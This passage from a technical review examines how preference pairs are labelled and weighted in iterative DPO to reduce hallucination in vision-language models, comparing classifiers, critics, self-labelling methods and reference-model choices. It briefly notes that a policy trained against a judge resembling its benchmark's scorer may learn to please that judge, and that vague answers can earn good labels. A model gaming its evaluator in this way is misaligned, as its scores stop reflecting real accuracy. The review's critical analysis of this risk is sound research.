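The problem is more common in *RLAIF-V* than these figures suggest, because its procedure draws up to two pairs at random from all those with different scores, so the chosen response isn't always the best answer. In the bus-stop example, it has a two-in-three chance of drawing the pair whose chosen response contains the umbrella error, even though an error-free answer is available.

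Methods that create rejected responses by adding errors can have the same problem. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) uses the model's original answer as the chosen response and a version with added errors as the rejected one, so any hallucination in the original can remain in the chosen response.

Yu, Xu and colleagues address this with an absolute threshold. An answer can be chosen only if their classifier gives it a hallucination probability below 0.5. In the bus-stop example, the third answer could be chosen, and the other two could only be rejected. If the policy had produced only the first two answers, the prompt would give no pair.

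### Training the classifier

The classifier is Qwen2-VL-7B, an open multimodal model, with an added output layer that predicts whether an answer contains a hallucination. Its input is the image, the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, so it can compare the policy's answer with the reference as well as with the image.

Yu, Xu and colleagues built a training set from 8,400 answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, rated each answer from 0 to 6 without seeing the image. It received the image's COCO object labels, the question and a reference answer. Ratings of 0 to 2 meant that the answer contained a hallucination, and ratings of 3 to 6 meant it did not. The researchers used only these two categories for training.

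On held-out data, the classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3 90% of the time. This figure does not measure agreement with people or with the images. If DeepSeek-V3 were right 90% of the time and the two models' errors were independent, the classifier would be right 82% of the time.

DeepSeek-V3 labelled the responses from text alone, which limited how accurate its labels could be. COCO's object labels omit colours, actions and most background details. When a response mentioned something that was in neither the object labels nor the reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 could not tell whether it was correct or invented. The model was told that the reference answer might be incomplete and that it should be cautious, so it probably let some false details through.

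The instructions also count an uninformative answer as free of hallucination if it makes no false claim about the image. In one example, a photograph includes a sign that reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The sample answer says that the photograph shows an airport but that its exact location cannot be determined. This answer is labelled free of hallucination, although the model failed to use the sign. A policy could therefore receive good labels for vague answers.

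The labelling procedure closely resembles MMHal-Bench's scoring, including the 0-to-6 scale. Training with this classifier may therefore teach the policy to produce responses that this kind of judge scores highly, as well as to describe images correctly, so the method's MMHal-Bench results deserve some caution.

Classifier errors also make the threshold less effective. Suppose the classifier labels 10% of hallucinated answers as clean. If all five answers to a difficult prompt contain hallucinations, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass. The procedure then produces a pair with a hallucinated chosen response, which the threshold was meant to prevent. A relative ranking would still be worse, because it would produce such a pair whenever the five scores differed.

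The classifier needs a reference answer as well as the image, so it can be used in fewer cases than a claim counter, which can label answers about any photograph. Writing references for new kinds of image, such as medical scans or pictures of factory equipment, would require experts. Existing references may also contain errors, particularly those from VLFeedback, where models wrote the answers.

Yu, Xu and colleagues argue that classification works better than a reward model. They point out that their policy hallucinates much less than the one that Sun and colleagues trained with a larger reward model and human comparisons. But the two projects also used different training algorithms and sources of answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labeller.

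### Critics trained to compare answers

Claim counters and hallucination classifiers detect only false statements, while a general-purpose critic also evaluates whether an answer is useful, detailed and relevant. In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained such a critic by fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision, an open multimodal model, on 113,000 evaluation examples.

In about 73,000 of those examples, GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, scored a single answer and justified the score in writing. The other 40,000 contain a preference between two answers, or a tie. Some of these comparisons came from people and others from GPT-4V's ratings, and GPT-4o wrote the reasons for all of them.

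In each round of iterative DPO, the policy samples five answers to every prompt. The critic then compares every answer with every other in both orders, because the order of presentation can affect its judgement. This takes 20 comparisons per prompt. Let $a_{ij}$ be the score that the critic gives answer $j$ relative to answer $i$, when $i$ comes first. The total score for answer $i$ is:

$$r_i=\sum_{k\neq i}a_{ki}-\sum_{l\neq i}a_{il}$$

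The first sum measures how well answer $i$ does against the others, and the second how well the others do against it. If the critic adds a constant bonus $b$ to whichever answer is shown second, then $a_{ij}=q_j-q_i+b$, where $q$ is an answer's quality. The bonus appears equally often in both sums and cancels, leaving $r_i=2\sum_{k\neq i}(q_i-q_k)$. The answer with the highest $r_i$ becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest the rejected response.

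This is a relative ranking with no threshold. Five poor answers can still produce a pair with a hallucinated chosen response.

Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds with different labellers while keeping the starting model and the prompts the same, which makes their experiment one of the more direct comparisons of labellers. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter policy after the third round, and higher is better. LLaVA-in-the-Wild and WildVision-Bench test general conversation about images.

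| Labeller | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.19 | 90.7 | 54.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision without critic training | 3.79 | 98.6 | 66.6 |
| Reward model from Sun and colleagues | 4.01 | 97.5 | 64.1 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 3.91 | 100.3 | 67.3 |

LLaVA-Critic gave the best results on the two conversation benchmarks, but the older reward model, trained on human comparisons, did slightly better on hallucination. LLaVA-OneVision produced most of the improvement even without critic training. With the 72-billion-parameter policy, LLaVA-Critic's labels led to a higher MMHal-Bench score than the reward model's, 3.77 against 3.67. MMHal-Bench is small, so gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 between labellers are weak evidence.

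A second comparison shows more clearly how the labeller's criterion affects what improves. Starting from LLaVA-1.5-7B, training with LLaVA-Critic raised the score on MMHal-Bench, which measures hallucination, from 1.94 to 2.07, while RLAIF-V raised it to 3.04. On WildVision-Bench, which tests conversation, the score rose from 20.4 to 29.2 with LLaVA-Critic but fell slightly to 19.2 with RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V used 33,800 prompts and LLaVA-Critic 9,400, which may explain some of the difference on hallucination but cannot easily explain why the model trained on more data did worse at conversation. The gains seem to depend on the labeller's criterion, which was general quality for LLaVA-Critic and the number of false claims for RLAIF-V.

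On 2,000 comparisons from a public website where people vote on model answers, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic agreed with the human preference 72.2% of the time, excluding ties. GPT-4o agreed 73.4% of the time, and LLaVA-OneVision without critic training 64.0%. These figures aren't comparable with RLAIF-V's 96.7% agreement with people, because RLAIF-V counts ties as agreement and the website's voters may care about much more than accuracy.

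A successor, *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), keeps the 40,000 comparisons but removes GPT-4o's written explanations. It trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning, with most of the reward given for choosing the same answer as the original label. The model had to develop its own reasoning, although some of the labels still came from GPT-4V. Its score on VLRewardBench, a test of multimodal judges, rose from 50.7 to 61.5.

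Wang, Li and colleagues use the critic to select among a model's answers at test time, but it could also label pairs for DPO. They found that models trained to reason about images often became worse judges, so a stronger policy is not always a better labeller. Vision-R1, which is based on the same Qwen model, scored only 29.3 on VLRewardBench.

### Changing the criterion during training

HAIT, a 2026 method for training image-captioning models, changes its labeller's standard as training proceeds, whereas the labellers above apply the same standard in every round. It uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, so its labeller gives each caption a numerical reward rather than choosing between two captions.

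In the first pass through the data, a hallucination reward and an adversarial reward each have a weight of 0.4, a language model's rating of the caption has 0.15, and a basic reward has 0.05. In the second pass, the weight of the adversarial reward rises to 0.7 and that of the rating to 0.2, while that of the hallucination reward falls to 0.1. The aim is to teach the model to describe what is visible before concentrating on subtler errors. Iterative DPO could do the equivalent by changing the labeller's criterion between rounds.

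The language model that rates the captions has only 4 billion parameters and is not given the image. It compares each caption with several reference captions and scores it from 1 to 5. In a check on 250 captions, its average scores were within 0.1 of the human ratings at every level, but averages can match even when individual ratings are wrong. The need for reference captions also limits HAIT, as it does the classifier.

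Some of the errors that remained after HAIT training involved objects whose presence could not be labelled with certainty. These were often small objects, such as a kitchen knife, that even a person could not confidently identify at the image's resolution. Others were large objects that were mostly out of view. In such cases, the image does not contain enough information to justify a yes/no label.

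### Cost, dependence and missed errors

The three labellers that supply preference pairs differ in the work they require and in where their knowledge comes from:

| Labeller | Work for each prompt with five answers | Larger or proprietary models used | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim counter | Five splits, then one question per claim | LLaVA-NeXT 34B; Llama 3 70B for training examples | Omissions; false claims that LLaVA-NeXT accepts |
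| Hallucination classifier | Five classifications and a reference answer | DeepSeek-V3 for training labels | Vague answers; false details outside the reference |
| LLaVA-Critic | 20 comparisons | GPT-4o and GPT-4V for training labels | Errors in an otherwise helpful answer |

The classifier takes the least compute to run. Labelling five answers to each of the 7,600 prompts that Yu, Xu and colleagues collected would require 38,000 classifications. At ten claims per answer, a claim counter would have to answer 380,000 questions, as well as split the answers into claims and write the questions. However, the classifier also needs training and reference answers, some of which came from paid human annotators.

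Open models avoid fees to a proprietary provider, but they still use computing time. Xiong and colleagues estimate that three rounds of labelling with GPT-4o would cost about 690 dollars, and they call LLaVA-Critic a cost-free alternative. Data collection for RLAIF-V's 7-billion-parameter model took 48 hours, including the time spent generating answers. On eight GPUs, at an assumed 2 dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost about 770 dollars. The two figures cover different datasets, but cost seems a weaker reason to use an open labeller than independence from proprietary models and the ability to inspect the labeller.

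A stronger model does not necessarily give reliable visual labels either. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues built a separate benchmark, they found that GPT-4V misjudged which objects were present and how many there were. They instead gave text-only GPT-4 a description of each image, averaging 706 words, which people had corrected and checked. These descriptions were far more detailed than the object lists that DeepSeek-V3 received, but writing them for every training image would be too expensive.

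More recent models still miss many errors in long descriptions. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether models can find hallucinations that another model has inserted into captions. GPT-5.2 found 75% of simple insertions, and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B found 71%. After one round of filtering to remove errors detectable from the text alone, the figures fell to 64% and 56%. The remaining errors are closer to those a labeller most needs to catch, because they sound plausible and can only be detected by checking the image.

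False alarms were also common. After the filtering round, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 0.48 and recall of 0.64 on the benchmark, which implies that only about 38% of what it flagged was an inserted error. A claim counter built on the same model might do better, because answering one question about one claim is easier than finding the exact location of an error in a long caption. Even so, if a labeller wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, a description with 20 true claims has a 46% chance of losing at least one point.

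## Labelling by the model being trained

The model being trained can also label its own answers. It can use the probability it gives each answer, its reply when asked which of two answers is better, or the implicit reward, which measures how far training has raised an answer's probability. Most self-labelling methods also use information from another source, so their results are not evidence that self-labelling works on its own.

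### Two methods from 2024

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, started with the model's own probabilities. A plausible sentence can have a high probability even if it doesn't fit the image, so they added a score from CLIP, which measures how well a text matches a picture. The score for a sentence $s$ is:

$$R(s)=\lambda R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)R_T(s)$$

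$R_T$ is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the sentence's tokens. $R_I$ is 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the sentence, with negative values set to zero. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.9.

The model writes several candidates for each sentence, and the procedure extends those with the highest and lowest scores. The answers with the highest and lowest sums of sentence scores become the chosen and rejected responses, respectively. Every round uses the same 13,000 or so prompts and images, with the previous round's model as the DPO reference.

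As written, the formula gives the model's own probabilities almost no influence. A 20-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has an $R_T$ of about 0.01, while a cosine similarity of 0.25 gives an $R_I$ of 25. However, Zhou and colleagues report average rewards close to 0.5, so their code probably scales the two scores differently. The combined score also gave a higher benchmark average than CLIP alone, 72.4 against 67.5.

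Training ran for five rounds on LLaVA-1.5, and the evaluation measured the share of descriptions of 500 COCO images that mentioned an object not in the image. This test differs from Object HalBench, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in earlier sections.

| Round | 7B model (%) | 13B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.8 | 48.3 |
| 1 | 26.6 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
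| 4 | 19.0 | 27.4 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 28.0 |

The first round brought almost three-quarters of the 7B model's improvement. Shorter answers don't explain the later gains, because the average length was slightly higher after round 5 than after round 1. The 13B model's answers became longer than before training.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*, had the model judge its own answers directly. In their method, SIMA, the model generates one answer by greedy decoding and another by random sampling. It then receives both answers, the image, the question, a reference answer and two examples of how to judge. It is prompted to select the answer that describes objects, relationships and attributes more accurately, and the answer it selects becomes the chosen response.

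SIMA's model labels its own outputs, but it is given a reference answer, which makes the task easier because the model can compare the texts without using the image. The references come from LLaVA's training data, which GPT-4 wrote without access to the images.

On 500 pairs, the model's choices matched the researchers' 89.8% of the time with the three criteria in the prompt and 78.2% without them. The effect of the more accurate labels on object hallucination depended on the test. On 5,000 COCO images, the share of the 7B model's answers containing a false object fell from 50.8% to 40.9% with the criteria and to 41.5% without them. On Mementos, which tests descriptions of image sequences, the F1 score for objects rose from 39.3% to 46.1% with the criteria but only to 41.6% without them.

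Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried using the reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. This reduced the rate on the COCO images only to 47.3%. The references were more useful for judging the model's answers than as chosen responses. Human-written answers were also poor chosen responses in *RLAIF-V*.

They tested repeated rounds on the 13B model, using 17,000 newly drawn prompts in each. Its average benchmark score rose most in the first round and less in the second, then levelled off in the third. They acknowledge that because the model judges its own responses, the method depends on the model's current abilities.

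### IRIS and the implicit reward

A later method uses the implicit reward, which text-only methods such as DICE and SeRA had already used to select training data. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, applied it to hallucination in LLaVA-1.5. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on 5,700 human-corrected answers from the RLHF-V dataset. This is the calibration, or warm-up.
2. Sample five answers to each prompt from the current model, at a temperature of 0.7.
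3. Score each answer by comparing its probability under the current model with its probability under the previous version.
4. Make the highest-scoring answer the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, then filter the pairs.
5. Train on the pairs with a multimodal form of DPO, and return to step 2.

Let $\pi_0$ be the model after the warm-up, $\pi_{-1}$ the original model and $\pi_t$ the model after round $t$. In round $t$, an answer $y$ with $|y|$ tokens has two implicit rewards, one computed with the image $m$ and one without it:

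$$r_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x,m)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x,m)}\qquad r_{\text{text}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}$$

The final score, which Li and colleagues call Rectified Visual Guidance, subtracts a penalty when the reward is higher without the image:

$$S=r_{\text{image}}-\gamma\max(0,\;r_{\text{text}}-r_{\text{image}})$$

The penalty weight $\gamma$ is 0.7. Suppose an accurate description of the bus stop has an image reward of 0.10 and a text reward of 0.04. It gets no penalty and scores 0.10. If a description with the imaginary dog has an image reward of 0.12 and a text reward of 0.32, it scores $0.12-0.7\times0.20=-0.02$. The image reward alone would rank the description with the dog first.

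In the first round, the score measures how much the warm-up raised an answer's probability, so the labels depend indirectly on the human corrections in the warm-up data. The procedure also uses a corrected answer directly, as the chosen response, if the length filter flags a pair or the pair's ranking clearly conflicts with the corrected answer.

The training loss adds two terms to standard DPO. One makes the chosen answer more probable with the real image than with a heavily noised copy, and the other discourages drops in the chosen answer's probability.

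The results for the 7B model were:

| Stage | Object HalBench, response level (%) | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.7 | 40.4 |
| After warm-up | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| After round 1 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| After round 2 | 8.7 | 11.3 |

AMBER's Cover score rose from 50.1% to 51.1% over the process, so the final model did not reduce errors by mentioning fewer real objects. The 13B model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 49.3% to 18.6% after the first round and 10.0% after the second. Li and colleagues stopped after two rounds because a third lowered scores for general conversation.

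Most of the 7B model's improvement on Object HalBench came from the warm-up, which fine-tuned the model on human-corrected answers before it had labelled anything. The warm-up accounts for two-thirds of the improvement if the starting rate is 54.7%, and more than half if it is 43.3%, the figure from a separate experiment in the paper.

The later improvement also comes partly from the noised-image term in the loss. With only the standard DPO loss, the hallucination rate was 18.0% on Object HalBench and 30.7% on AMBER, and the AMBER rate was worse than after the warm-up. Adding the noised-image term reduced the rates to 10.2% and 10.4%. That term compares one answer under two versions of the image, so it can teach the model to rely on the image even when the two answers are ranked wrongly.

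Li and colleagues also compared three ways of scoring the answers:

| Score | Object HalBench, round 1 (%) | Object HalBench, round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text reward only | 17.9 | 15.2 |
| Image reward only | 18.3 | 14.1 |
| Full score | 17.3 | 8.6 |

The text reward, which the model computes without the image, did about as well as the other rewards in the first round. The largest gap was one percentage point, or about three of the 300 descriptions. The first-round labels may therefore reflect which statements people tended to keep or remove in the warm-up data, rather than any judgement about the image.

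In the second round, the full score did much better on Object HalBench, but its advantage on AMBER is less certain. The paper gives two different AMBER hallucination rates, 14.5% and 12.8%, for $\gamma = 0$, which leaves only the image reward. These differ by 1.7 points, which is more than the 1.5 points between the lower rate and the full score's 11.3%.

Li and colleagues tested IRIS without the warm-up, which uses human corrections, and report that self-generated pairs reduced the Object HalBench rate from 43.3% to 18.3% in two rounds. However, without the warm-up, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{-1}$ are the same model, so the published formula would score every answer zero in the first round. The experiment must have used another score or reference model, and its result doesn't show whether the published formula works without human data.

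The main practical advantage of IRIS is speed. Sampling and scoring answers to 5,700 prompts took 1.5 hours on eight H20 GPUs. Scoring only requires the model to compute the probabilities of its answers, whereas a method that counts claims needs a separate query for every claim.

### RLAIF-V 12B

In the 12-billion-parameter version of *RLAIF-V*, OmniLMM both generates the answers and judges them against the image. Llama 3 8B still prepares the yes/no questions, but it doesn't receive the image. The labeller is a version of OmniLMM that had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

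Yu, Zhang and colleagues ran four rounds. The response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 19.4% to 4.5%, and the mention-level rate from 10.9% to 2.9%.

The improvement was smaller on broader tests. MHumanEval consists of 146 prompts, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench, and people check the answers for any kind of hallucination. The hallucination rate fell from 52.7% (77 answers) to 35.6% (52 answers). This result is valuable because it doesn't rely on an automatic judge. On MMHal-Bench, the rate fell from 36.5% to 32.3%, a difference of only four answers.

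After training, the model can also use its implicit reward to choose among several answers to a user's prompt. This is called best-of-$N$ selection: the model samples $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward. For an answer with $T$ tokens, the length-normalised reward is:

$$\bar r(y)=\frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,m,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,m,y_{<t})}$$

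Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. Dividing by $T$ reduces a bias towards short answers. Suppose two answers have 50 and 100 tokens, and each token has a log-ratio of −0.02. The totals are −1 and −2, so without the division the shorter answer would score higher, even though the average per token is the same.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues checked the effect of normalisation on answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the 12B model's reward to choose from 64 samples. Without normalisation, the chosen answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples; with it, they were 3.9 words longer.

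For the 12B model, choosing from 16 answers reduced the hallucination rate on MHumanEval from 35.6% to 29.5% and on MMHal-Bench from 32.3% to 26.0%. The response-level rate on Object HalBench stayed at 4.5%. Selection therefore helped most with errors that remained common after training, but it required generating 16 answers for every prompt.

The reward also improved the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. It was a better selection criterion than perplexity, which measures how probable a text is under a model. So the change in probability during training seems to carry information about accuracy that the probability itself does not.

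### Errors the model cannot see

The main objection to self-labelling is that a model cannot mark errors it does not detect. Suppose the model mistakes the closed umbrella at the bus stop for an open one. It writes "an open umbrella" and, when asked whether the umbrella is open, answers "yes", so the false claim passes the check.

Training could even strengthen the mistake. If one sample correctly describes the umbrella as closed, the model will judge that description wrong. The correct answer can then become the rejected response, and DPO will make it less probable.

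The usual reply is that checking one claim is easier than writing a whole description. When the model writes a description, the words already written can make it likely to mention an object that isn't in the image. A direct question about that object removes most of this context, so the model may reject a claim it made itself.

Another reply, from Li and colleagues, is that training can still make progress with imperfect labels if the chosen response is better than the rejected one more often than not. This argument works well for random labelling errors, which partly cancel out over many pairs, but less well for consistent misperceptions. A labeller could be right about 90% of all pairs and still be wrong about nearly every pair that involves a closed umbrella.

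The objection and the replies may apply to different errors. Suppose a model's descriptions contain 100 false claims, and the model labels 70 of them false when asked directly. If training removes 80% of those 70, 14 of them remain, along with the 30 that the model labelled true. Labelling would now miss 30 of the 44 remaining errors, or 68%, up from 30%, so another round with the same labeller could correct fewer errors.

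To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the model and an independent labeller judge the same answers, train one copy of the model on each set of labels, and compare the errors that remain. The papers on these four methods provide only indirect evidence, partly because three of the methods draw on outside information about the images:

| Method | What the model contributes | Outside information about the images |
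|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Self-Rewarding | Probability of each sentence | CLIP's image-text score |
| SIMA | Choice between two answers | Reference answers |
| IRIS | Implicit reward | Human-corrected answers |
| RLAIF-V 12B | Yes/no replies about single claims | None during labelling |

RLAIF-V 12B is the best evidence against a strong version of the objection. OmniLMM, the model being trained, made all the visual judgements, and human checkers found fewer hallucinations after training. A model can therefore use its own judgements to correct some of its errors.

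The form of the question matters a great deal, which helps to explain why. The same labeller agreed with people far more often with claim splitting than with a single overall score. However, the labeller was LLaVA-NeXT and the answers came from LLaVA-1.5, so the experiment didn't measure how often a model detects its own errors.

Zhou and colleagues also had LLaVA-1.5 choose between two of its own answers without using CLIP. The share of the 7B model's descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 48.8% to 24.0%, close to the 21.0% that their full method reached after three rounds. This seems to conflict with the *RLAIF-V* experiment, where training on overall scores from a larger labeller had almost no effect. Choosing between two answers may be easier than scoring each one separately, but the experiments also used different prompts and benchmarks.

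Other results from the same paper suggest that outside information still helps. For the 13B model, self-judgement reduced the rate to 37.0%, while the full method reduced it to 28.0%. In a separate test on the 7B model, raising CLIP's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the rate from 40.8% to 21.0%. CLIP may still miss some of the same details as LLaVA, because Zhou and colleagues matched its image encoder to the one LLaVA uses, and neither score can recover a detail that the encoder loses.

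A lower hallucination rate doesn't prove that the labeller detected the errors, either. In the first round of IRIS, the text reward worked about as well as the image reward, even though it did not use the image. A model can improve on these benchmarks by learning to mention commonly hallucinated objects less often, without getting better at reading images.

The errors left in RLAIF-V 12B are consistent with this more limited view of self-labelling. Only 4.5% of its Object HalBench descriptions contained a false common object, but people found hallucinations of any kind in 35.6% of its MHumanEval answers. The two tests use different prompts, and the remaining errors could be ones that OmniLMM cannot detect or ones that four rounds did not correct. Asking OmniLMM about each remaining false claim would help distinguish these two kinds of error. If it labelled most of them as true, further rounds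 with the same labeller would be unlikely to help.

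## Updating the model in each round

After labelling, DPO trains the model on the round's preference pairs. The basic loop leaves three choices open: which model training starts from, which frozen model serves as the reference, and whether pairs from earlier rounds stay in the training set. Researchers have also modified the DPO loss to give some pairs or words more influence, or to make the model rely more on the image.

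### Starting model, old pairs and reference model

In the first version of *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues set out the loop as an algorithm. Each round uses its own set of instructions and continues training the latest model on only the new pairs. Collecting new feedback after every update would match the data to the model more closely, but they considered this too resource-intensive and said it made training unstable.

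Yu, Xu and colleagues also continue training from the latest model and discard the old pairs after each round. Unlike RLAIF-V, their algorithm samples new answers to the same prompts in every round.

A round could instead start again from the original model, so that damage from one bad round would not carry over. This makes most sense when training uses all the pairs collected so far, because the model would otherwise lose its earlier improvements. The newest pairs would still be off-policy for the original model, because a later model generated them.

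Keeping old pairs would not add much to the total time. RLAIF-V collects up to 8,000 pairs in each of four rounds. If each round trained on all the pairs collected so far, training would process 2.5 times as many pairs in total. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training time would rise from 6 hours to about 15, while data collection would still take 48.

The stronger reason to discard old pairs is that their rejected responses contain an earlier model's errors, which the current model may no longer make. But the earlier finding that OmniLMM's pairs also improved other models suggests that pairs from a different model can still be useful. The published results for these two systems do not isolate the effect of discarding old pairs.

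The choice of reference model changes what the round aims for. If $r$ is the reward that the labels imply, the ideal result of round $t$ is one of the following:

$$\text{reset reference: } \pi_t\propto\pi_{t-1}\,e^{r/\beta}\qquad\qquad \text{fixed reference: } \pi_t\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$$

Resetting the reference model to the current model at the start of each round allows more drift over many rounds, because the KL penalty then limits only how far the model moves within a round. If the reference stays fixed at the original model $\pi_0$, the penalty limits the total distance from $\pi_0$.

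Yu, Xu and colleagues reset the reference model to the previous round's model, as Zhou and colleagues did in Calibrated Self-Rewarding. The RLAIF-V algorithm passes only the latest model and the new pairs to the DPO step. This suggests that the reference is a frozen copy of the latest model, the usual default in DPO software, but the description of the loop does not specify the reference.

The reference also determines how much influence each new pair has at the start of a round. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers have 100 tokens each, and the current model's average log-probability per token is higher than the original model's by 0.4 on the chosen answer and 0.1 on the rejected one. If the reference is still the original model, the log-ratios are 40 and 10. At $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 3, so the pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(-3)=0.047$. If the reference is reset to the current model,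 both log-ratios are 0 and the weight is 0.5, more than ten times as large.

In iterative DPO, the current model has just produced the rejected answer, so it may still make the same error often. A fixed reference can nevertheless give the pair a low weight, as if the model had already learnt to avoid that answer. This is an argument for resetting the reference when the pairs are on-policy.

### Two recipes

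RLAIF-V repeats one set of training settings four times, while Yu, Xu and colleagues use a different set in each of two rounds:

| Setting | RLAIF-V, every round | Yu, Xu and colleagues, round 1 | Yu, Xu and colleagues, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | Sampled from the latest model | Reference answer | Sampled from the latest model |
| Rejected response | Sampled from the latest model | Sampled answer with a hallucination | Sampled answer with a hallucination |
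| Loss | DPO | DPO plus a likelihood term | DPO with pair weights |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Passes over the pairs | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| Batch size | 8 | 24 | 32 |

Yu, Zhang and colleagues use 4,000 instructions per round. Over four rounds, training processes up to 128,000 pairs, counting repeats. If both rounds of the other recipe use 6,400 pairs, that recipe processes 38,400 pairs, less than a third as many.

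The learning rates are not directly comparable, because Yu, Xu and colleagues train with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA usually works best with a higher learning rate than full training. The researchers also freeze the vision encoder, so only the connecting module and the language model change. This training can't recover image details that the encoder loses.

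Round 1 is off-policy because its chosen responses are reference answers. Yu, Xu and colleagues argue that off-policy training is poor at removing a model's own hallucinations, so it may seem odd that they begin with it. Their main aim in this round is to make the answers longer. To help with this, they add a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{round 1}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-0.2\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)$$

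The added term rewards the model for making the reference answer more probable, regardless of how the rejected answer's probability changes. It therefore teaches the model to copy the style of the reference answers. This imitation is deliberate, whereas *RLAIF-V* treats style as a confounder and tries to remove it.

The larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point while it learns from this unfamiliar text. To reach a margin of 1, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 when $\beta=0.1$ but by only 2 when $\beta=0.5$. With the larger $\beta$, each pair's influence therefore shrinks after a much smaller change in the model.

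Round 1 reduced hallucination on Object HalBench by only about six points, but it may have prepared the model for round 2, much as the warm-up did in IRIS. No reported experiment skips round 1, so its contribution to the final result is unclear.

### Weighting pairs with a model of ties

In round 2, Yu, Xu and colleagues give some pairs more weight than others. They sort pairs by the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses:

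- **Easy pairs** have a large positive margin, so further training on them adds little.
- **Hard pairs** have a large negative margin, either because the distinction is difficult or because the label is wrong.
- **Boundary pairs** have a margin near zero, and the researchers expect the model to learn most from them.

The method uses the Rao-Kupper model, a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, to give boundary pairs more weight and the other two groups less. A pair counts as a boundary pair to the extent that the Rao-Kupper model predicts a tie.

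Let $d$ be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The Rao-Kupper model gives the chosen response these probabilities of winning and losing:

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+\nu e^{-d}}\qquad P(\text{loss})=\frac{1}{1+\nu e^{d}}$$

The parameter $\nu$ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. A tie takes the remaining probability. Subtracting the two fractions from 1 over a common denominator gives:

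$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{(1+\nu e^{-d})(1+\nu e^{d})-(1+\nu e^{d})-(1+\nu e^{-d})}{(1+\nu e^{-d})(1+\nu e^{d})}=\frac{\nu^2-1}{(1+\nu e^{-d})(1+\nu e^{d})}$$

The win probability printed in the paper has $e^{d}$ where it should have $e^{-d}$, which would make a better response less likely to win. With $\nu=3$ and a margin of $d=4$, the printed formula gives the better response a 0.6% chance of winning, while the correct one gives 94.8%. The mistake does not affect training because the method uses only the tie probability, which stays the same when $d$ changes sign.

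Each pair's loss is multiplied by this weight:

$$w(d)=P(\text{tie})+\frac{2}{\nu+1}$$

At zero margin, the tie probability is $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$, so the weight is 1 for any $\nu$. If $\nu=1$, ties are impossible, every pair has a weight of 1, and the loss is plain DPO. Yu, Xu and colleagues use $\nu=3$, which gives a tie probability of 0.5 at zero margin. At a margin of 4, the tie probability falls to 0.046 and the weight to about 0.55, though the weight never drops below 0.5.

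Each update treats the weight as a constant. Otherwise, the model could lower its loss by changing the weight instead of learning the preferences.

Plain DPO already weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-d)$. The pair's total influence is the product of the two weights:

| Margin $d$ | Added weight $w(d)$ | Plain DPO weight $\sigma(-d)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
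| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A pair's total influence is highest at a margin of about −1.4, where the implicit reward moderately favours the rejected response. The method roughly halves the influence of possible labelling errors compared with plain DPO, but even a pair at −4 still has slightly more influence than one at zero.

Resetting the reference model also changes which pairs count as hard. Every margin is zero at the start of a round, so all pairs have the same weight. A pair develops a large negative margin only if training on other pairs makes its rejected response more probable relative to its chosen one. The pair may be mislabelled, since it conflicts with the rest of the data, or it may contain a rare kind of image.

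In the ablation, Yu, Xu and colleagues trained with and without the weights on identical data:

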